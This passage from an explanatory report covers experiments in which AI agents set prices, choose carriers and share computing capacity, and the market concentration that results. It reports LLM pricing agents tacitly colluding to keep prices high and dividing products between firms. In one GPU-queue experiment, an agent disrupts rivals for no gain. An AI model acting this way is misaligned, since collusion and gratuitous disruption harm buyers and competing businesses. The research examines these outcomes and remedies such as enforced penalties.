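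Requests then spread out as well. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one, but their share of recent choices settled at about 42%. Random choice would have given them 18%. In one run, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%, while its price rose to the simulation's maximum.

Prices in this market follow a simple form of congestion pricing. If customers ask a carrier for π times the tonnage it can move in a day, the next day's price is

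*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ [1 + 0.10 (π − 1)],

within an upper and a lower limit. Ezaki and colleagues also ran versions with 0.05 and 0.02 in place of 0.10. The favourite lost its customers more slowly, but by day 30 its share was about the same. They conclude that the capacity limit spread the demand and that prices only set the pace.

Prices still moved quickly in the slowest version, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. A favourite with 30 requests faced roughly ten times more demand than capacity, and a carrier in that position would raise its price by 18% in a single day. A version with fixed prices would better test what capacity limits can do alone.

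Newcomers benefited from the crowding. One carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25 from only four reviews. It carried 81 loads over the month, because shippers who could not get their favourite carrier or did not want to pay its price tried others, and its rating rose to 0.84. But as shippers adjusted, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and their average gain from a load fell by half.

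Some of the remaining concentration came from real differences between buyers. Ezaki and colleagues told some agents to minimise cost and others to put reliability first. In the last days of one run, the cost-minimising agents chose carriers that charged 0.50 on average, while the agents that put reliability first chose carriers that charged 1.48, so the two groups favoured different carriers.

### Longer lists, spare capacity and mixed models

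The platform can change these results by limiting how many carriers it shows each agent. When each GPT agent saw a random selection of up to 10 of the 20 carriers, the top three received between 26% and 31% of first choices at the end of the month. They received 40% when the list had 15 carriers and 43% when it had all 20.

Most of this rise occurs because longer lists allow more agents to choose the same carrier. If each agent sees three carriers chosen at random, a given carrier appears on only 15% of the lists, so the agents can't all choose it, as they can when every list has 20 carriers. Ezaki and colleagues found that longer lists made agents less likely to choose the first day's favourite when it was listed. They chose it 57% of the time from lists of 3 and 14% of the time from lists of 20.

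Concentration also depended on the model. With all 20 carriers on the list, Gemini agents gave the top three 51% of their first choices, while Claude agents gave the top three between 25% and 31% at every list length. Claude agents had the same favourite on the first day, so their lower figure must come from how they reacted afterwards. The experiment does not show what they did differently.

Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better than anything else Ezaki and colleagues tried. Compared with ten runs of the standard market, it cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and raised the shippers' average gain from 0.19 to 0.41. Carriers served loads that would otherwise have gone unshipped, so the increase did not come only from their profits.

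The platform handled the shippers one after another and updated the remaining capacity each time, so a later agent could see that its preferred carrier was nearly full and choose another at once. On the first day, the HHI of requests was 0.11 instead of 0.31. Agents can learn what other buyers have done from a capacity figure, as they can from a download count, but a low remaining capacity gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

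Showing a popularity score, by contrast, had no clear effect in either direction, although counts changed the outcome a lot in the song market. The freight agents could also use prices and ratings, and a popular carrier was often full or expensive, so popularity was a less useful guide. There were only five runs, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Mixing models from the three companies also had no clear effect. The top three carriers received 41% of first choices, compared with 46% when all agents were GPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixing can have little effect when the models favour the same carrier. The 41% is also close to the average of the separate figures for GPT, Claude and Gemini, so there is no sign that the mixture itself helped. In this market, switching every shipper to Claude would have reduced concentration more than mixing models did.

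The agents probably agreed more closely on the first day than real shippers would. All 50 had the same prompt except for their priority, whereas real firms would write their own instructions and have contracts with particular carriers. Ezaki and colleagues therefore describe the first-day agreement as an upper bound. A carrier's reliability had no effect on whether a load arrived, so the simulation cannot show how much better a market would work if agents had more accurate ratings.

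### Choosing the cheapest or the fastest

Agents can also favour the same seller because they all apply the same simple rule. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for services such as repairs or medical treatment, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer can't easily check. In each market, four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, interacted for 16 rounds. The paper compares the results with a 2011 experiment in which people played nearly the same game.

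Among people, experts who had any customers in a round averaged about 1.5 or 1.6, roughly what would be expected if four customers each picked an expert at random (about 1.6). Among language models, the average was between 2.5 and 4.0, depending on the rules and on what the experts' prompts told them to care about. At 4.0, all four customers chose the same expert.

The language-model customers chose mainly on price, so the cheapest expert got most of the business. With ordinary agents and no special rules, the market was more concentrated than the human one, but customers paid less, 4.66 on average compared with 5.35. When a customer had a serious problem, the experts chose a treatment too weak to solve it nearly every time, compared with 73% of the time among people. Experts instructed to be fair to customers almost never did this, but their markets were just as concentrated.

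The figures show that a small price advantage can bring a seller nearly all the customers in a round. This would matter much more if one seller had permanently lower costs. The study measures concentration within each round, so it does not show whether any expert became dominant over all 16 rounds.

Speed can have the same effect as price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and accept an offer. The first offer to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first generally gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors.

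The order of the search results mattered much less. When a list contained three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often. Agents thus read the whole list before deciding whom to contact, but tended to accept the first reasonable offer.

Whether this concentrates a market depends on who answers first. As in the contests for jobs described earlier, a courier whose agent is always slightly faster could win most of the work it can handle, while random delays would keep the couriers' shares equal. The experiments did not follow a market over time, so they do not show which would happen.

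More choice did not help customers in this market either. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may contact more.

### Do better models agree more or less?

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models copy popular choices less, but a study of trading agents seems to point the other way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in share price, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Any competent trader buys an underpriced share, so the researchers first subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between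 price and value. They then measured how similar the remaining parts were for each pair of models.

The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more alike they traded. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. This fits the result from the freight market, where mixing models from different companies had little effect. The statistical evidence is probably weaker than Ross and colleagues report, because their 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs.

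The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The models in the trading scenarios answered separately and never saw one another's trades, so their similarity comes from shared preferences. The song experiment measured copying, or how much agents changed their choices after seeing what others had chosen. A more capable agent may copy others less and rely more on its own analysis, while that analysis becomes more like that of other capable agents.

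The song experiment offers some support for this explanation. Before the agents saw any counts, the Gini was 0.528 for reasoning models and 0.395 for the others, so agents running on the better models seem to have agreed more when they chose alone. The support is limited because the experiment measured agreement among copies of one model, whereas Ross and colleagues compared different models.

Better models could therefore make a market more or less concentrated, depending on what agents can see. When agents saw counts and a ranking, the song markets of the reasoning models were less unequal than those of the other models (0.722 against 0.838), because the reasoning models' weaker copying outweighed their stronger agreement. If a market hid what other buyers had chosen, agents could not copy those choices but would still tend to agree, so better shopping agents could send more of the work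 to the same few couriers.

Agreement among agents is useful when they are right. In a simulated stock market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to a share's true value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every agent read the same false commentary, which understated the share's value by 25–30%, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. The study did not measure who ended up with the money, but shared errors could also determine which sellers survive. If every shopping agent in the city read the same false report that a courier was unreliable, the courier could lose nearly all its customers at once.

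## Laboratory experiments with pricing agents

Courier agents that can see one another's prices may undercut each other, as the agents in AI-Work did. Or they may learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and tacit collusion can then keep prices supracompetitive, meaning higher than independent, competing sellers would settle on. Researchers have also looked for such collusion among fuel stations and online sellers, but in a laboratory market they know every cost and can calculate the competitive price.

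### A market with four sellers

Most of the experiments use versions of the same market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes one with four sellers. In each round, all four name a price at the same time, and each unit they sell costs them 1.00. Customers see the products as similar but not identical, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses many of its customers but not all. The fraction of potential customers who buy from seller *i* at price *p*ᵢ is

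e^((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − *p*ⱼ)/0.25)),

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Here that price is 1.33, and each seller earns 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four sellers would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge 2.05, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each.

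A seller might still hold back if it expects retaliation. Suppose that after any price cut, the rivals charge the competitive price forever. The cut then brings in an extra 0.14 once and costs 0.12 in every later round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for two sellers, and the same reasoning works for four. If δ is how much a seller values the next round's profit relative to this round's, the cut does not pay when

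δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

An agent that resets its price every hour easily meets this condition, because it has little reason to discount the next hour's profit by almost half. Retaliation also depends on rivals noticing the cut, and if they notice only one cut in four, δ must be at least 0.82. Meeting the condition means that high prices can last, but it does not guarantee that agents will reach them, because a market where everyone charges the competitive price is also stable.

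Lee measures the outcome with the collusion index,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ is their profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is their profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. A low value does not always mean low prices, though. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most customers buy nothing, and the index is about −0.4 even though prices are far above the monopoly level.

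Someone relying only on the HHI in this market would miss tacit collusion and mistake a price cut for the problem. Four equal sellers have an HHI of 0.25 whether they all charge 1.33 or 2.05, although their profits are about 2.5 times higher at 2.05. Buyers lose roughly 1.4 for every 1 that the sellers gain from the higher price, because 24% of potential customers buy nothing, compared with 2% at 1.33. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, buyers are better off, but the HHI rises to 0.59 because that seller takes 75% of all sales.

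### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested a two-seller version of this market with Q-learning, an older method of machine learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price is worth, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged toward the profit it made plus the discounted value of the best price it could charge next. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

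The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one of them cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, and then both returned to the high price. This looks like the retaliation that the theory requires.

Economists disagree about whether these high prices are collusive. According to Lee's summary of the dispute, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that prices can look collusive only because the programs explored too little. A program that stops experimenting early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. It then charges a high price, and a rival that has learned this could take its customers. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that the result depends on whether the program also learns from what other prices would have earned.

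Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a range of learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. PPO, a program designed to maximise total profit over time, moved toward the competitive price in five of its seven pairings. Two copies of UCB, a much simpler rule that cannot reason about retaliation, stayed close to the maximum price. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence that a program has learned to use the threat of retaliation.

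Trial-and-error programs also learn slowly. When every program in a market learned from its own profits, prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that firms would use such programs: their training is long and costly, and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no training in the market, so these doubts do not apply to them.

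### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish and colleagues ran the two-seller market with agents built on GPT-4. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation, and did not know that its rival was also an AI.

Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, but small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high they went. One prompt told agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. Another encouraged risky experiments and added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, the profitability prompt led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, the agents given that prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the prompts must have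 changed how much weight agents gave to this fact, not whether they knew it.

The results held with the much newer GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker results. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt and 29% of runs with the other prompt, and they hardly ever exceeded the monopoly price.

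To find out why agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for mentions of price wars. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned one, and nearly all of these were about avoiding it. The researchers then rewound the experiment to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. It set a substantially higher price. This shows that concern about price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the ordinary price increase it explains. An agent whose only note is a warning about price wars will probably give it more attention than usual.

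### Four companies' models in one market

Real couriers would not all use the same model. Lee took the cheapest current model from each of four companies (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek), set their reasoning as low as possible, and had them compete in the four-seller market for 200 rounds. Each combination ran 20 times.

When all four sellers used the same model, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers' prices never settled, and in 14 runs they drifted well above the monopoly price, so the negative index does not indicate hard competition. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative outcome.

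These failures suggest that some of the high prices in Lee's experiment came from inertia. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. About a third of the Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again. A rival could have undercut them repeatedly with little risk of retaliation, so the old objection about poor exploration applies to these language models too.

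In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek undercut Gemini, charging 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85. Gemini kept the whole market's prices high by opening at 3.00 and stopping its price cuts early, but the DeepSeek sellers earned about 22% more than the Gemini sellers. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most of the three collusive models, followed by Claude and then Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

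Lee reports no HHI, but the average profits of each model make it possible to calculate one:

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | HHI of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0.25 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.25 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.26 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
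| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.35 |

Sellers in the most collusive market split the profit almost equally. Profit was most concentrated in the least collusive market, where each DeepSeek seller earned almost five times as much as each GPT seller. GPT's drifting prices probably explain that gap better than competition does, because Claude and DeepSeek sellers split profit fairly evenly in a market with nearly the same average price. These figures are based on averages over 20 runs, so they leave out some of the inequality within single runs.

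Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Adding Gemini seemed to raise it, and adding Claude without Gemini seemed to lower it, but only the market with one of each model differed clearly from how its members behaved on their own. The ranking of the models will change as companies replace them.

### What the agents can see

The owner of a pricing agent decides what it sees and how it answers. Bichler and colleagues found that these choices can determine whether prices end up high or competitive, even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer.

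Some agents saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and chose one price per round. When two of these "history agents" competed, buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds they chose a set of probabilities from which the market drew their prices. When two of these "summary agents" competed, prices fell close to the competitive level and buyers received 95% of the gains.

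Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the standard two-seller market. Having agents answer with probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the rise in prices. The size of these effects is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and the results varied a lot. But both changes make it harder for an agent to follow its rival's behaviour, which fits the theory that high prices depend on sellers noticing their rivals' price cuts.

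Summary agents kept prices low but still earned 71–72% of all profit over 2,000 rounds against four kinds of trial-and-error program. They did this mainly by undercutting programs that were still experimenting with high prices. Profit became concentrated because the summary agents learned faster, and buyers benefited. The advantage might not last, since the programs had not finished learning. History agents lost much of their advantage against programs that could work out what every other price would have earned.

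Markets that mixed different kinds of agents produced almost every combination of price and concentration. The highest possible price was 0.36, and the competitive price was about 0.11.

| Sellers | Price at the end | Share of profit | HHI of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four history agents | 0.36 | Equal | 0.25 |
| One history agent and one with summaries, no reasoning | 0.36 | Equal | 0.50 |
| The same two agents, with reasoning | 0.34 | 96% for the history agent | 0.92 |
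| One history agent and two with summaries | 0.11–0.12 | 89% for the history agent | 0.80 |

Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.6 Terra left the price almost unchanged but gave one seller nearly all the profit. That seller kept undercutting a rival that stayed near the top price. In the last row, prices were competitive, but one seller still had most of the profit. In another pairing, the summary agent took 86% of the profit instead. Each row comes from a single run, so it shows that an outcome is possible but not how common it is.

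### Differences that weaken high prices

Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers one at a time. Their standard agents ran on a small, 32-billion-parameter open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two such agents with long planning horizons settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one of them was paired with an agent that pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. In the latter case, the better-informed agent usually charged slightly less than its rival, which would give it about 55% of sales.

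Against Q-learning programs, the language-model agents did not establish a stable high price. A difference in model size had almost no effect on prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, and the larger model charged slightly less than the smaller one.

Keppo and colleagues also added more sellers and concluded that this breaks up collusion. Their figures understate how high prices remained, because they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower. The last two columns use the competitive and monopoly prices for the actual number of sellers:

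| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the correct competitive price | Distance covered to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they may have agreed on it partly because it is a round number. Prices fell with a fourth and fifth seller, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive level. Their prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The lowest prices at that point averaged 1.51, so the other sellers' prices averaged at least that much.

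Concentration is a cause of high prices in these markets. If the number of couriers fell from a hundred to three for any reason, such as the compounding luck in the earlier models, the remaining three would find it much easier to keep prices high.

Differences between agents may also protect buyers less when the model is more capable. With GPT-5-mini, two patient agents ended 57% above the competitive price. Making one agent impatient lowered this to 36%, and limiting one agent's data lowered it to 42%, though each version had only five runs. An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect, lowering the price for two patient agents to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra's warning that a regulator was monitoring the market worked less well. With the profitability prompt, it cut a price-based collusion index from 0.57 to 0.24 and left six of seven runs above the competitive price.

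### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each taking a different part of the market. One courier might serve the north of the city and another the south, giving each a near-monopoly in its half. This form of tacit collusion has the most direct link to concentration.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, ran an experiment with two firms that made the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The firms chose how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as its total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and could not communicate. In all ten runs reported for this setting, each firm came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply, often making about 80 units of that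 product and 5 of the other.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with newer models and give the formula for demand, which makes it possible to compare this outcome with two others:

| Outcome | Units of each product (cheaper firm, other firm) | HHI for each product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 and 27 | 0.54 | 63 | 1,444 |
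| The typical division | 80 and 5 | 0.89 | 58 | 1,438 |
| Complete division at the monopoly price | 60 and 0 | 1 | 70 | 1,800 |

The typical division made each product highly concentrated, although the HHI over both products together is only 0.50. The firms produced so much that buyers paid less than under ordinary competition, and the firms earned slightly less. Some specialisation is also efficient here, because each firm makes what it can make more cheaply. The division would hurt buyers if the firms later cut their output to 60 units, which would be easier once each had a product to itself.

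Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market, issued warnings, fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them.

| Rules | HHI for each product | Runs with severe division |
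|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 50% |
| Written ban | 0.76 | 44% |
| Enforced penalties | 0.63 | 6% |

The HHI column is calculated from the increases over competition that the paper reports. The ban had little effect overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Keppo and colleagues' instruction worked far better on a similar model, but in a different market, where avoiding collusion only required charging less. Pairing models from different companies did not reliably prevent them from dividing the market either.

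Penalties clearly reduced concentration, but it is harder to tell whether they helped buyers. The program fined firms partly for having unequal shares, and the researchers then used unequal shares to score how collusive each run was. Under this score, a firm that won a product by being cheaper would look just as collusive as one that had stopped competing. The reported profits don't show whether buyers benefited either, because the "profit excess" appears to compare the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round.

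### Shelter and price wars

High prices can reduce concentration by keeping weak sellers in business. Suppose each of the four sellers in Lee's market pays 0.10 a round to rent a depot. At the competitive price each earns 0.08 before rent, so they all lose money and eventually one closes. The remaining three compete at a price of 1.37 and earn 0.12 each, which covers the rent. The HHI rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the four had colluded at 2.05 instead, they would all have survived and the HHI would have stayed at 0.25, but buyers would have paid about 50% more than with three competing sellers.

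A price war lowers prices at first and can close the firms with the least money or the highest costs. The survivors may then find tacit collusion easier. This can happen without any agent wanting its rivals gone. Deliberately selling at a loss to ruin rivals, which economists call predatory pricing, would be power-seeking.

The pricing experiments described here cannot show how often a price war leads to lasting concentration, because none of them lets a seller go bankrupt. A seller that earns nothing for 200 rounds can still set a price in the next one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list entry and exit among the things their market leaves out. Market-Bench allowed bankruptcy, but it ended too soon to show whether the remaining sellers would raise their prices.

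In Bichler and colleagues' market with one history agent and two summary agents, the history agent made all the profit in the last 100 rounds when rivals' prices were hidden, with prices close to competitive levels. If the sellers had had to pay rent, the two summary agents would have been the first to close.

High profits also attract new sellers. Garra added a third seller that set its price at random around the old competitive price of 1.47. With the profitability prompt, the two language-model agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33. In all seven runs, they ended slightly below the competitive price with such a newcomer, which is about 1.38. This suggests that tacit collusion may not last where entry is easy. But the newcomer did not try to make a profit and could not leave, whereas a real entrant might charge high prices too, or leave once prices fell.

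### Speculators who keep their winnings

The sellers in these experiments have nothing to spend their profits on, so the gains from collusion cannot compound. Traders, however, can reinvest their profits. Fish and colleagues cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), who found that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has worried that such programs might cooperate to benefit a few sophisticated speculators at other investors' expense.

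Dou and Goldstein have more recently studied speculators that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, several speculators might buy a stock early, let the rising price attract these investors, and sell to them at a higher price.

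If ten equally wealthy speculators shared such profits equally and reinvested them, their wealth would stay equal while their combined share of the market's wealth grew. An HHI calculated only among the ten would remain at 0.10, so the concentration would appear only in a measure that included the investors who had lost money to them.

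## Computing power and API quotas: experiments and working systems

Courier agents also compete for compute, which they need to plan routes, answer customers and work out bids. A supplier with too few chips has to decide whose work runs first, and a few agents may then capture most of the capacity. The agents may also ask for more in total than the supplier has, or leave chips idle while jobs are waiting. Of these three problems, only the first is in itself a form of concentration. Overload and idle capacity can hurt every agent equally, although they sometimes determine which agents go without.

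### Three agents and one GPU

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied capture in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* by having three agents, A, B and C, share one graphics processor (GPU). Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and tried to finish it as cheaply as possible. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24.

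Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for its first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. The second stage cost $120 at the low price and $600 at the high price, more than any agent could pay. Agents therefore had to do all their work in the low-price hours.

The agents queued in the order A, B, C, and each went to the back of the queue after finishing a stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. A moved C to the front this way in four of six trials and never moved B. C later moved A to the front in four trials and B in the other two.

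When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished their jobs, but B did not. When each guarantee cost $80, the alliance ended sooner. A and C each helped the other once, and A finished its job. A then had nothing to gain from paying for C again, so C completed only its first stage.

A's preference for C has a fairly innocent explanation. As A noted in its reasoning, B was already next in the queue, so a guarantee for B would have changed nothing. In some trials A also wanted an ally for the remaining cheap hours, which is an ordinary way to get a job done. In others its motive was less innocent. It expected no profit from the move but wrote, "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me." An agent that disrupts its rivals for no commercial reason does not meet the condition that no agent seeks power.

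The rules also limit what the experiment can show about fairness. Three jobs need 30 hours, so at most two agents could ever finish in the 20 cheap ones. Working through the rules gives these outcomes:

| Rule | Cheap hours used by A, B and C | Jobs finished | HHI of cheap hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Free guarantees | 10, 0, 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| $80 per guarantee | 10, 0, 6 | 1 | 0.53 |

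Without guarantees, every agent would have completed its first stage, but the two cheap hours left over would have been too few for any agent to complete its second. The agents finish two jobs under the alliance and none under the equal division.

The fee looks better in the paper than in the table because Huang and colleagues count a monopolisation failure only when some of the agents use up the whole cheap period. With the fee, four cheap hours remained when B's turn came, but its first stage needed six. The fee broke up the alliance but left cheap hours idle and halved the number of finished jobs.

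Six trials are very few, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many of them had a fee. The experiment is reasonable evidence that agents can discover how to trade places in a queue without being told to cooperate. We can infer little from it about how often they would do so on a real computing cluster, where a supplier probably wouldn't let customers reorder the queue for one another.

### Asking for too much

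In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing capacity. One agent made images, and the others handled text, video, code and voice. In each round, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the total *R* was above 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/*R*)².

Five requests for 4 units each exactly fill the server's capacity. If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets 5.6 units and they get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, and half the server's capacity is lost. But whatever the others do, an agent gets more by asking for more, up to the limit of 8. Five agents that each try to do their own job well will therefore predictably overload the server.

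Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first prioritized the quality of the agent's own work, the second prioritized staying within capacity, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third reduced the waste, but the agents overloaded the server under all three.

This kind of overload does not concentrate capacity by itself. The server cuts every request by the same percentage, so five agents that ask for the same amount still get equal shares. But an agent that holds back gets less. If it keeps asking for 4 while the others ask for 8, it gets half as much as each of them.

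*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested whether more capable models are better at avoiding overload. In each round, groups of three or four agents decided individually whether to request one unit of a shared resource. They knew the capacity, group size and recent demand, but could not communicate. If too many agents requested a unit, the round failed for every agent that had done so.

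With four agents and two units, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in only 31.25%. Coin tosses are independent, but Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents with the same history and similar reasoning tend to reach the same conclusion at the same moment. After a few quiet rounds, for example, they may all decide it is a good time to ask.

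The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence, as Mori and Johnson partly acknowledge. The mix of personalities they gave the agents may have differed between the two sets of runs, and personality had a much larger effect than model size. In groups of three larger models with one unit to share, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. The models are also old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

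Some agents in these groups went a long time without getting a unit. Across all 43 runs, about half of the agents asked in roughly 85% of rounds and rarely succeeded, because they kept overloading the system. About a quarter asked in only 20% of rounds, and their longest spell without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. The remaining agents asked in about 59% of rounds and succeeded much more often. A few agents got nothing in 100 rounds, including some that had asked every time. No agent had to push another out for this to happen. But the runs had different lengths and settings, so these averages do not show how unequal any single group was.

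Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that a more varied mix of models can also make overload worse. The experiment used seven agents, built on very small language models with at most 410 million parameters, and a system with capacity for one to six of them. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, a population with varied models that learned from experience overloaded the system more often than seven suitably weighted coin flips. When capacity was above that level, the same population overloaded the system less often than the coin flips, and overload almost disappeared.

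The threshold comes from how the agents grouped themselves. In the version where agents could sense one another's behaviour, they typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When one group asks and the other holds back, demand is three or four, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of five.

When capacity was scarce, however, identical models that learned did even worse than varied ones, because all seven could make the same choice at once. Weighted coin flips did best, but setting the odds requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, which Johnson's agents did not know.

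Johnson also reports that some agents won often while the system failed. With a capacity of one, agents in the favoured camp won 84% of rounds even though 92% of rounds ended in overload. An agent in this game also wins by holding back in a round that overloads. Nobody could have obtained the resource in more than about 8% of rounds, so the winners must have won mainly by holding back, and their high win rate doesn't show that they captured the resource.

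### Leaving capacity idle

Agents that make the same choice can also waste capacity by crowding one server while another sits idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, who built the freight market with 50 shippers, tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (October 2026). They gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could run six jobs per round and server B two.

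In a simple version with both servers working, all 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten agents A rejected then all switched to B, which completed two. The remaining eight all went back to A. Two rounds would have been enough for all 16 jobs, but two jobs were still waiting after three. This happened in all 12 groups that could see how many requests each server had received. When the researchers hid those counts, the jobs finished sooner.

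In the main experiment, A was out of order at first and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. The experiment was set up so that the agents had used only B until then. Agents given the basic instructions, or a reminder of the existing rules, chose A in none of 1,152 decisions after it recovered. A 69-word description of how A might recover led 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents to try A when the status report was detailed, but only 1% when the report was compact.

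Finding the spare capacity did not mean using all of it. In the next test, nine jobs remained, there was one round left, and every agent saw a record of a job that had succeeded at A. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2),

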